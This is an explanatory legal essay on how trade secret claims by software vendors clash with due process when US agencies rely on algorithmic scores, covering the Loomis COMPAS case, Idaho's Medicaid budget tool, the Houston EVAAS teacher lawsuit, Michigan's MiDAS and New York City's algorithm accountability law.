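# Trade secrecy and due process when governments use vendors' algorithms

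## Trade secrets and due process: the two legal claims

State and local governments in the United States use automated decision systems, software that makes decisions or helps officials make them. Such systems rate teachers, estimate whether defendants will reoffend and set care budgets for disabled people. Agencies often buy the software, or the scores it produces, from private companies, called vendors. Vendors compete with one another, and many treat the workings of their products as trade secrets. People who receive bad scores have a competing claim under the Constitution, which requires a state to give notice and a meaningful hearing before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. A hearing about a score may not be meaningful if nobody present can check how the score was produced.

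### Who can see what

The vendor can see the whole system. The agency sees what its contract gives it, typically the scores, the data it supplied and a user's guide. The affected person usually sees a score and perhaps some of the data behind it. An agency may therefore know little more about the system than the person it is judging. Some agencies write their own software and decide for themselves whether to keep it secret.

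Secrecy can cover one layer of a system and leave another open, and each layer can hide a different kind of mistake.

| Layer | Mistakes it can hide |
| --- | --- |
| Existence and purpose | An agency uses a score at all, or uses it for a job its designers never had in mind |
| Input data | A wrong arrest count, a missing record, another person's file |
| Equations and weights | Faulty arithmetic, or a factor that counts for too much or in the wrong direction |
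| Source code | A program that does not carry out the equations its designers wrote down |
| Results of validation tests | A tool that predicts badly for this population even when the data and the sums are right |

To check a single score, a person needs the input data, the equations and the weights. Anyone competent can then recalculate the score and compare the two results. Source code matters mainly when they differ. If the score ranks a person against other people, their data are inputs too, which makes the check harder and raises privacy problems. Recalculation cannot reveal a bad formula that was applied correctly. To detect one, the person needs the validation results or the data the designers used to build the formula.

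### The trade secret exemption

Anyone can try to obtain these layers through a public records request, a legal demand for documents that an agency holds. Texas has a typical law. The Texas Legislature's *Government Code* directs officials to construe the act liberally in favor of granting requests, and then lists exemptions, one of them for trade secrets. The definition reaches "all forms and types of information", and the list of examples in LegalFix's *Section 552.110* (2019), a reprint of the statute, includes formulas, programs, code and methods. Information of any such type is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

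1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
2. It has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Both conditions concern the owner and its competitors. Neither depends on why someone requests the information, so both apply to a teacher trying to check her own score just as they would to a rival company.

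The vendor must prove its claim. The agency notifies the vendor of the request, and the vendor may send arguments to the state's Attorney General, who decides. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a decision is due within 45 business days, with a possible extension of ten. Someone who may be facing an appeal deadline can therefore wait nine weeks, or eleven with the extension.

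Two rulings on requests to Houston's school district show that vendors must prove their trade secret claims. In the Texas Attorney General's *OR2020-31736* (2020), the education software company Blackboard objected to the release of emails between district staff and contractors, arguing in part that its contract made the material confidential. The ruling rejected that argument because an agency cannot use a contract to exempt itself from the act. It upheld the trade secret claim for some passages but ordered the district to release the rest, because Blackboard had not supplied the "specific factual evidence" that the statute requires. Another company, Ion Wave Technologies, lost entirely in the Texas Attorney General's *OR2020-25100* (2020). Some of its contract fell within a class of contracting information that the trade secret exemption does not cover, and the company failed to prove its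 claim for the remainder. Copyright is a separate obstacle, because a Texas agency must let people inspect copyrighted records but need not make copies for them.

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, two law professors, tested how far public records laws reach in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs to learn what policy judgments the programs embodied and whether they were useful and fair. In almost every case, the responses contained too little information to tell. Agencies and vendors made over-broad trade secret claims, but Brauneis and Goodman considered the lack of records a bigger obstacle. Many agencies had never written down their objectives or tests, or had never obtained the vendor's account of how it developed the program. Records laws cover only documents that exist and that the agency can obtain.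 The study describes practice from at least eight years ago, but *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a review of statutes and case law on technologies such as license plate readers, found that officials still regularly relied on exemptions, even in states that define a public record broadly.

### What due process requires

A person bringing a due process claim must first show that a protected interest in life, liberty, or property is at stake. Property here includes legal entitlements, such as a job during a contract term or a benefit for which the person qualifies. Someone who merely hoped for a job or a benefit has no claim of this kind, even if their score was very bad.

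If there is a protected interest, the next question is how much process the state owes. Courts usually answer it with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 decision of the U.S. Supreme Court, which weighs three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
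3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Secrecy matters most to the second factor. Disclosure has high value as a safeguard if it would let people catch errors that nothing else catches. But a claimant can still lose under the test, as Eldridge did when the Court held that the government could stop his disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing.

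The Constitution binds government agencies, such as school districts and Medicaid departments, but ordinarily not the companies that sell them software, because a vendor usually does not act as the state. The claimant therefore sues the agency, and the usual constitutional remedy is an order that the agency disclose the information it has, improve its procedure or stop relying on the score.

### Wisconsin: a score with secret weights survives

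Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included an assessment by COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. It rated him high risk on all three of its ten-point scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The sentencing judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, in ruling out probation. Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores.

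The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports a 7-0 vote with two concurrences. The protected interest was not in doubt, since Wisconsin defendants have a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information. On the secrecy, the majority compared the case with two older cases, *Gardner* and *Skaff*, instead of working through the three *Mathews* factors. The defendants in those cases had been unable to see presentence information at all. The majority found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could dispute the scores by pointing to other evidence. He could also verify the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with the answers about him, including how many times police had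 arrested him (12).

This reasoning covers only the input data. If all 21 answers were right but the weights were wrong, Loomis could not have found out. Because of the secrecy, the parties could not even agree on basic facts about the tool. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, and the state argued that it only compared men with men and women with women. The majority did not establish which account was true, but held that the use of gender promoted accuracy.

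The evidence on COMPAS's validity was mixed. A New York study had found its recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department concluded that it was reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study. Loomis's expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

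What saved the sentence was largely the limited role that the justices gave the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis did not argue that the other grounds were insufficient. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry written warnings:

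- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
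- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing.

The warnings may make a judge more cautious about a score. They give the defendant nothing with which to recalculate it.

### Idaho: a secret budget formula fails

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, involved about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who received Medicaid care at home or in the community. The state's Department of Health and Welfare set each person's budget every year. In 2011 it cut many budgets without explaining why. According to the complaint, quoted in Courthouse News Service's *What's the Big Secret?*, some cuts were as high as 42 percent. Participants who appealed could learn the assessor's inputs and the final figure, but not the steps between them.

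The department called the missing part a trade secret in its reply to the lawsuit, according to The Spokesman-Review. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, gave the same account to Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The department had built the budget tool itself, from its own records, so no vendor owned the formula and the agency was claiming commercial secrecy for its own rules.

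The claim failed quickly. The court held a hearing on February 3, 2012, and granted a *Temporary Restraining Order* (2012). According to Eppink, the judge said from the bench that cutting someone's care for a secret reason blatantly violated due process. A later injunction barred further reductions until the department sent adequate notices and made the documents behind its calculations available for copying.

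The tool turned out to be simple. It started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer on the assessor's form. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which gives $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Anyone with the list of amounts could check the addition. It was harder to judge whether the amounts made sense, and the plaintiffs hired experts to do that. Eppink estimated the cost at about $50,000.

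*Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, drew on their work. The department started with 3,512 participant records and had to discard about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Others had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, or impossible values, including one budget of $24 million. In the end, the statistical software could use 733 records. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, but nobody there had checked the actual number. When the department still let staff reconsider budgets by hand, 62 percent of the budgets rose on reconsideration. Chief Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, and ordered the department to plan repairs and regular testing.

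A vendor's secrecy did come into the case over a different document, the SIB-R, a booklet that assessors used to score each participant. The publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt owned the copyright. Participants could look at the questions and responses but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher warned of lost sales and of people learning to answer to the test. Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors. The scores strongly affected the budget, and assessors copied them by hand from about twenty pages onto worksheets, where an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Nobody could prove such an error without the booklet. The publisher's commercial interest is not among the three factors as the Supreme Court worded them, but Winmill weighed it and found that a protective order and disclosure of only the necessary pages would meet most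 of the concern.

The parties settled the question of the formula. Under the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), participants and applicants may inspect and copy the department's past, present and future budget methods, along with the software and data.

The Idaho plaintiffs had two advantages over Loomis. First, the software's figure effectively set their budget unless an appeal changed it, whereas Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. Second, they obtained the formula early and could show that it was flawed by examining it directly. Loomis had to rely on studies of offenders in other states. Neither ruling bound the federal court in Texas where Houston's teachers were suing over their scores.

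Idaho's later history shows the limits of an order against the agency. By 2023 the department planned to replace the SIB-R with an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which refused to let participants have the user's manual "under any circumstances" and declined to renew its contract. The department asked the court to keep the manual from participants. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023). She called the assessment a "black box" without the manual, and noted that the association sold the manual on its public website. She could not make the association renew the contract, but suggested as an alternative that the department provide independent assessors, trained on the tool and with access to the manual, who could help participants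 challenge their results and testify for them.

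## The Houston teachers' case

In 2014 a group of teachers and their union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued the Houston Independent School District in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The district rated teachers with EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores by comparing the pupils' growth with expected growth. SAS kept the program secret from both the teachers and the district. In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* allowed the teachers' claim about secrecy to go forward and rejected their other claims.

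### From test scores to a rating

A teacher's raw EVAAS score compares the average growth of her students with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024), written for a later Texas program, describes one method, which calculates an expected score for each student and compares it with the actual score. A teacher meets expectations if her students grow as much as they would have with an average teacher.

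Houston did not use the raw score directly. It used the Teacher Gain Index, which is the raw score divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the raw score is. The index determined the teacher's rating:

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 or more, but less than 2 | Above |
| -1 or more, but less than 1 | No detectable difference |
| -2 or more, but less than -1 | Below |
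| Less than -2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers each have a raw score of -3.0. If the first has a standard error of 1.49, her index is -3.0 / 1.49 = -2.01, and she is "well below." If the second has a standard error of 1.51, her index is -3.0 / 1.51 = -1.99, and she is only "below." Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, wrote that there is no meaningful difference between those two index values.

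Chance affects the ratings even when the arithmetic is right. If the errors follow a normal curve, about 2 percent of exactly average teachers will score below -2, and about 16 percent will score below -1.

### What a low score could cost

Student performance counted for 50 percent of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 through 2014 and 30 percent in the 2014-15 school year. EVAAS may have had more influence than that, since the teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom instruction with it. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith found a genuine dispute about the facts.

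In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals partly on progress toward that goal. The school board's monitoring system used -2.00 as the cutoff. The district never came close to the goal, since only 20.3 percent, 24.4 percent and about 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

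It is unclear how many of them lost their jobs because of the scores. When Courthouse News asked how many teachers the district had fired, a spokeswoman told it to file a public records request. The union's president identified 12 members on continuing contracts whom the district had moved to terminate over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post before any termination proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers whom it had proposed to dismiss or not renew, citing their performance and their students' lack of progress. The education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of value-added models, puts the number at 221 terminations in one year, but Smith's opinion contains no such figure.

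### The ruling on secrecy

The district asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. To get it, the district had to show that nobody genuinely disputed the important facts and that it was entitled to win under the law. Smith had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the teachers.

Smith first considered whether the teachers had a protected property interest in their jobs. Those on continuing contracts did, because the district could end their contracts only for good cause. Those on probationary and term contracts had one until the contract expired. The district argued that the teachers had to show an actual loss. He answered that damages might require an actual loss, but these teachers wanted only a declaration and an injunction, for which a realistic threat was enough. The district's exit goal, its nonrenewal policy and the termination letters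 showed such a threat.

He then considered what the district owed a teacher before dismissing her. In 1970 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had set minimum standards, including that a school must give the reason for a termination in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Texas law also gave teachers a hearing, where they could have a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. The teachers complained that a hearing could not expose a wrong score if they had no means of checking it.

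Smith defined an accurate score narrowly. It was one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, from the right data, with properly working software. Whether such a score really measured good teaching was a separate question. On the narrow definition, the evidence strongly favored the teachers:

- The district did not calculate the scores, did not audit them and did not hire anyone else to audit them.
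- The district conceded that teachers who tried to reproduce their own scores would fail.
- Rothstein could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the computer code than any teacher would get.
- The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but it would not promptly correct one teacher's score.

The district explained in its own list of frequently asked questions that correcting one teacher's information meant running the analysis again for the whole district, at the district's expense, and that the new run could change every other teacher's results. Smith reasoned that if one wrong score could change all the others, a teacher could not be sure her own score was right unless she could check the data behind everyone's.

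Publishing the source code would not have solved the problem, because a teacher would also have needed test scores for all her students, past and present, and for the students across the state with whom SAS compared them. The district gave her a list of the students linked to her and the share of their instruction she was responsible for. The district said that teachers could also see test scores, but Smith found that the documents it cited did not support this. At most, a teacher could see some records for certain students.

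### The urine samples in Banks

The teachers relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 Fifth Circuit decision. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were gone by the time the controllers wanted their own tests. They had received a description of the laboratory's general methods and had been able to cross-examine its director, but the Fifth Circuit held that due process also required a chance to test the samples on their own behalf, because the laboratory's tests were the only meaningful evidence against them.

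Smith agreed that the same rule protected the teachers. Like the description of the laboratory's methods, the district's explanations of EVAAS told a teacher how scores were produced in general but gave her no way to check her own. He thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine and widely accepted, while the district itself admitted that academics were vigorously debating value-added models.

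The comparison is imperfect because the samples in *Banks* had been destroyed, while SAS still had its program. An outside expert with full access could in principle have checked the scores. Smith did not decide whether an independent audit arranged by the district would satisfy due process. The language of *Banks* suggests it might not, because the controllers had a right to test the evidence themselves.

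The district tried to distinguish *Banks* by arguing that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point." Smith replied that EVAAS scores ran to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The district also argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it. Smith found this unbelievable given the district's policies. The case differs on this point from *State v. Loomis*, where the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence.

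Finally, the district argued that *Banks* had not required a private laboratory to reveal proprietary information, and that due process did not allow the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but said this did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If an agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on a secret algorithm and cannot provide due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact."

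This remedy avoids a direct conflict between the two legal claims. The vendor loses a use for its product, and perhaps a customer, but keeps its secrets. A teacher who wins is protected from losing her job over the score in the future, but she may never learn whether it was wrong and gets no help in clearing her name.

### How secret was EVAAS?

SAS was not a defendant, and its account of its openness differs from the evidence in the case. No one contradicted Rothstein's testimony that EVAAS was a "black box" without the company's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* (2023), written for Michigan, acknowledges that the program code is proprietary but says the methods and algorithms have been in the open literature for more than 20 years. It also says that researchers, including statisticians at the RAND Corporation, have replicated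 the models. SAS's *Methodology Overview* (2026), written for Utah, includes equations for the model.

Both accounts may be largely right. A researcher can build a similar model from published equations and study how it behaves on other data, but a teacher trying to reproduce a score needs to get the same number as SAS, from the same data, to two decimal places.

An example in SAS's Michigan document shows why someone checking a score must know exactly how the program treats missing data. Ten students take a test in two successive years, and their average gain is 5.8 points. If two of the earlier scores are missing, there are two simple ways to estimate the gain. Averaging the gains of the eight students with both scores gives 6.9. Subtracting the average of the eight earlier scores from the average of the ten later ones gives 4.6. SAS uses the example to argue for its own, more complex method.

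### Why a poor but checkable score could be lawful

The teachers also argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to use at all. This was a substantive due process claim, which concerns whether a government policy is acceptable in itself, however fair the procedure. Under the very lenient test that applied here, the policy only had to be a rational means to a legitimate goal. The district's goal was to have an effective teacher in every classroom.

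The teachers claimed that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, that its scores were volatile, and that they often disagreed with other measures of good teaching. Smith assumed that these criticisms were correct and still ruled for the district. Rothstein had conceded that there was fairly good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' effects on test results. Smith also drew on three rulings from other states:

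- In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's use of a value-added model for teachers whose own subjects or students it did not cover. The judges accepted that the model might be a poor way to improve teaching, but found it rational to think that it would help.
- In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a federal court in Tennessee reached a similar result on school-wide scores from TVAAS, another SAS product. Its example of a truly irrational measure was rating teachers by whether the local baseball team had a winning season.
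- In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), another federal court in Tennessee rejected a challenge by teachers who had missed out on bonuses. It held that they had no protected property interest in a bonus, and that relying on results with 68 percent statistical confidence was rational.

The *Trout* court reasoned that a 68 percent confidence level must be enough because a civil plaintiff can win with 51 percent. The comparison is weak because a confidence level describes how often a statistical method captures the true value over many uses, not the probability that a particular teacher is ineffective. But the ruling did not depend on it, since the rationality test is so easy to meet.

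The vagueness claim failed because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how EVAAS worked. A rule can be clear and still be unfair or prone to error. The equal protection claim, over alleged pressure on supervisors to match their ratings to EVAAS, also failed. Smith did not see how that practice sorted teachers into classes, and he had already found the system rational.

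Together, these rulings leave a district free to use a crude measure of teaching as long as a teacher can check how her score was calculated. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System*, a study of more than 1,700 Houston teachers' results, found EVAAS about as valid and reliable as other value-added models, but possibly more biased. SAS defends the reliability of its estimates, but reports that only about half of the teachers rated ineffective on three years of data were still rated ineffective three years later. SAS interprets this as a sign that teachers can improve, though some of the change could also be chance. A teacher could not learn which explanation applied to her by checking the calculation.

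### The settlement

Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, note that federal challenges to value-added models had failed until this case. Amrein-Beardsley had testified for the teachers. The teachers' success was limited, however. Smith had refused to end the case before trial, but he had not made a final judgment or issued an injunction, and a trial-level ruling does not bind other courts.

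The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016, before the ruling. That did not end the lawsuit, because it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS. In October 2017 the two sides settled. The teachers' national union, the American Federation of Teachers, announced the terms in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*:

- The district will not use value-added scores to terminate a teacher as long as she cannot independently test or challenge the score.
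- A panel of district and faculty representatives will discuss the appraisal process and make recommendations.
- The district will pay $237,000 toward the teachers' legal fees and expenses.

The first term follows the logic of the ruling. The district could use value-added scores again if a vendor made them checkable, but the union's president said that no vendor was willing or able to do so. As the union described it, the promise covers terminations, although the lawsuit had also asked the court to stop the district from using scores to refuse to renew contracts. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, likewise reported a bar on using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination.

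Texas still uses EVAAS for another purpose, the Teacher Incentive Allotment, which gives districts extra state funding for teachers they designate as effective. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM*, the state checks these designations against EVAAS data. Teachers might find it harder to bring a due process claim over this use. If courts followed *Trout*, a teacher who missed out on extra pay would have no protected property interest, however secret the calculation.

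### How far the reasoning reaches

The settlement ended the case before the Fifth Circuit could review Smith's use of *Banks*. It is unclear whether any court applied or rejected his reasoning in 2025 or 2026. In 2019, a federal appeals court considered a related problem in a Michigan case. The plaintiffs had sued in 2017 over software that wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud. SAS was one of the contractors they sued, but the appeal concerned only state officials.

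The software, MiDAS, looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers'. It also spread a person's earnings evenly over each three-month quarter. If someone received benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS would divide the $1,300 by the quarter's 13 weeks and treat the person as having earned $100 a week in January. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why the person was suspected. If the person did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, MiDAS issued a fraud finding. The penalty was four times the benefits involved, on top of repayment. According to the complaint, the state's auditor reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud.

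The Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim to proceed. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, Judge Clay (2019) wrote that people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property. The officials blamed the software, but he answered that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that they had put it into operation and enforced its findings. He also refused to require an earlier case about similar software, because officials could then escape liability by adopting new technology.

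This supports one part of the Houston ruling, that an agency remains responsible for decisions it hands to a computer. It does not settle the question of trade secrets. The Michigan claimants said they had not learned why the state suspected them, whereas Houston's teachers knew the reason, a low score, but could not check the score.

The Michigan claim narrowed greatly after the two sides exchanged evidence. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw), the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 for the last two state officials in the case. By then the trial court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a wider class, and four individuals remained. None had lost ongoing benefits. The state had sent each of them notices with a right to appeal, and had collected money or denied new benefits only months or years later. The majority held that the officials had qualified immunity, which protects officials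 from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right, because no earlier case had clearly condemned notices like these. It did not decide whether the notices satisfied due process. One judge dissented and would have let a jury hear the claims.

Qualified immunity would not have helped Houston's school district, because it protects individual officials from damages and the teachers had sued the district itself for an injunction. But it makes it harder for people to win compensation after they have lost money or a job because of an automated decision system. The 2023 majority also wrote that it would have reached the same result if state employees had handled every step instead of MiDAS.

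## AI Now's impact assessments and New York City's task force

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University that studies the social effects of AI, proposed that agencies deal with secrecy before they buy an algorithm. Houston's teachers, by contrast, had spent three years in court over scores their district had already bought. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) bases its process partly on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies prepare before major projects.

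### The process AI Now proposed

1. The agency reviews the system before it signs a contract, while it can still negotiate or walk away. The review also covers systems that an agency gets as gifts or through grants. New Orleans police, for example, got a data platform free from the company Palantir, which made it less visible to the city council.
2. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, followed by each system's purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable. It then assesses possible inaccuracy, bias and harm, explains how it will address them, and sets out how outside researchers will get access.
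3. The public comments on these disclosures, and the agency answers.
4. If the agency does not fix a problem after the comment period, people can take it to an oversight body or a court. They might argue that the agency left out a system, overlooked an important concern or let a vendor make overbroad trade secret claims. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system.
5. The agency repeats the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If little has changed, a minimal update is enough.

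Reisman and colleagues thought a reasonable definition for an education agency should cover EVAAS, among other systems. Their process would have required Houston's school district, before licensing EVAAS, to consider whether teachers or outside experts could check its scores.

Reisman and colleagues called the fourth step a "due process challenge period". It lets people contest a system or the agency's assessment of it. This differs from the hearing that Houston's teachers wanted, because a teacher facing dismissal needs to contest her own score. They suggested that an agency might also use the assessment to explain how individuals can appeal, but did not require this.

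### What vendors could keep secret

Reisman and colleagues accepted that some core parts of a system have commercial value, but thought this was unlikely to be true of the system's existence, why the agency acquired it, or the results of the agency's own assessment. They also wanted contracts to make vendors waive secrecy over information needed for accountability, including at least information about testing, validation and disparate impact. Disparate impact is when a system affects one group, such as a racial minority, worse than others.

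An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, because it can still choose another vendor. Reisman and colleagues therefore expected vendors to compete on openness. That requires at least one vendor willing to open its system, and according to Houston's teachers' union, no vendor of value-added models was willing. An agency in that position would have to do without the product or accept the secrecy.

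A vendor that agreed to the minimum waiver could still withhold its equations, weights and source code. Reisman and colleagues did not think this would prevent most audits. They thought auditors could examine many systems without the source code, using the inputs, the outputs and a basic description of the algorithm. An agency could give researchers the training data or a record of past decisions to search for patterns.

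Their reason was that some harms show up only across many cases. In New York City, more than 80 percent of the people police stopped under the "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. Counting all the recorded stops revealed this pattern without any need for source code, while an explanation of a single stop would not have revealed it.

The argument is sound for bias across groups, but much weaker for a person who needs to verify one score. Suppose a system gives 200 out of 10,000 people the wrong score because clerks mistyped their records, and the mistakes fall evenly across racial groups. An auditor who compares the scores with what later happened could reasonably conclude that the system is accurate and even-handed. The 200 people would still have wrong scores, and they would not learn this from the audit.

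Inputs and outputs can help an individual if the agency will run the system again. Someone whose file lists 12 arrests instead of 2 could ask for a new score with the correct number to see whether the mistake affected the result. But a rerun will repeat any fault in the program itself, and the person still needs the equations and weights to detect it. In Houston even a rerun was impractical, because it would have had to cover the whole district.

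Reisman and colleagues thought it unreasonable to assume that everyone has the time, knowledge and resources to check a system themselves, so they wanted communities to be able to call on experts they trusted. They suggested giving these experts access within about six months of a system's launch. Someone who got a bad score in the first month might miss an appeal deadline before the experts had access, although the public could ask for an earlier outside review if the agency's own assessment was inadequate.

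AI Now had two worries about its proposal. The first was that agencies could come to treat assessments as a formality, so it included a right to challenge them. The second was that outside audits could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and affected communities, while in-house auditors might have conflicts of interest. It suggested paying outside auditors or funding an independent oversight body, similar to an inspector general's office. Both worries also apply to individuals, because a right to inspect a formula is of little use to someone who cannot afford an expert.

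### New York's source code bill

James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, had already proposed a more direct approach. On August 24, 2017, he introduced a bill on algorithms that agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, the bill would have required agencies to publish the source code on their websites and let the public submit data and see the results.

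Vacca wanted families to be able to find out why the education department had assigned a child to their sixth-choice high school. He also hoped to improve teacher evaluations. He told Education Week (2017) that they could give the same teacher very different scores from year to year.

The school example shows the limits of publishing code. Neil Dorosin, who had helped set up the city's school assignment system, pointed out that its matching algorithm was already public and explained on Wikipedia. Many people still did not understand it. To check an assignment, a family would need its own list of choices, the school's admission rules, and probably information about competing applicants. The right to submit data might have helped more than the code, because a family could have changed its list and seen whether the result changed.

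The committee held a hearing on October 16, 2017, which Vacca recalled as its best attended in recent history, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Most public comments supported the bill. Noel Hidalgo, who ran the civic technology group BetaNYC, argued in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)* (2017) that neither copyright nor trade secrets should prevent government from being accountable.

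City officials and the technology industry objected. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the city's information technology department, said that publishing the code would provide "a roadmap for bad actors" to attack important city systems, and that the city might struggle even to identify the relevant code for some older systems. Officials also feared that people would game the systems once they understood them. Taline Sanassarian of Tech:NYC, a trade group with about 500 members, said that making companies' proprietary information public could discourage local firms from doing business with the city.

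These objections were mainly to public disclosure. The city could have addressed much of the commercial objection by disclosing a system's workings only to the person it affected, under a duty of confidentiality, as the judge in Idaho did with the assessment booklet. Instead, the council dropped disclosure altogether.

The bill lost its disclosure requirements in stages. One draft from the autumn of 2017 would have required the mayor to publish a list of all the automated decision systems that agencies used, with their purposes, and either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed explanation of why the city could not release it. The version that the committee adopted on December 7 had no disclosure requirements and only set up a task force. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" by outside groups that accompanies an official one, traces these changes.

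Vacca had told Education Week that the feedback would lead to significant revisions, so the objections clearly mattered, but they do not fully explain the result. The council also removed the requirement to list systems and their purposes, even though such a list would reveal no code and few commercial secrets. The council passed the bill 47-0 on December 11, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

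The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) required the task force to recommend, among other things, a procedure for people to request and receive an explanation of a decision that a system had made or influenced. But the final text did not require disclosure that would reveal proprietary information, and it let the chairs restrict attendance at meetings where such information might come up.

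The law did not define "proprietary information" or assign anyone to decide whether a vendor's claim was valid. In Texas, the Attorney General makes that decision.

### A task force with few examples

De Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. It had 20 members, including three chairs who were city officials. Among the members were Meredith Whittaker, who had written AI Now's proposal with three others, and Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC. Other members came from universities, civil rights groups and city agencies, including the police and education departments.

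The task force's members could not agree on how to define an automated decision system. Local Law 49 defined it as a computerized algorithm used to make decisions or help make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted that, read literally, this might cover an employee adding up a spreadsheet column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it included every important system, while others thought this would make the recommendations unworkable. After months of discussion they had not agreed on a narrower definition, and instead suggested criteria for deciding which systems to address first, such as a system's effects on people's liberty or finances and how easily it could be explained.

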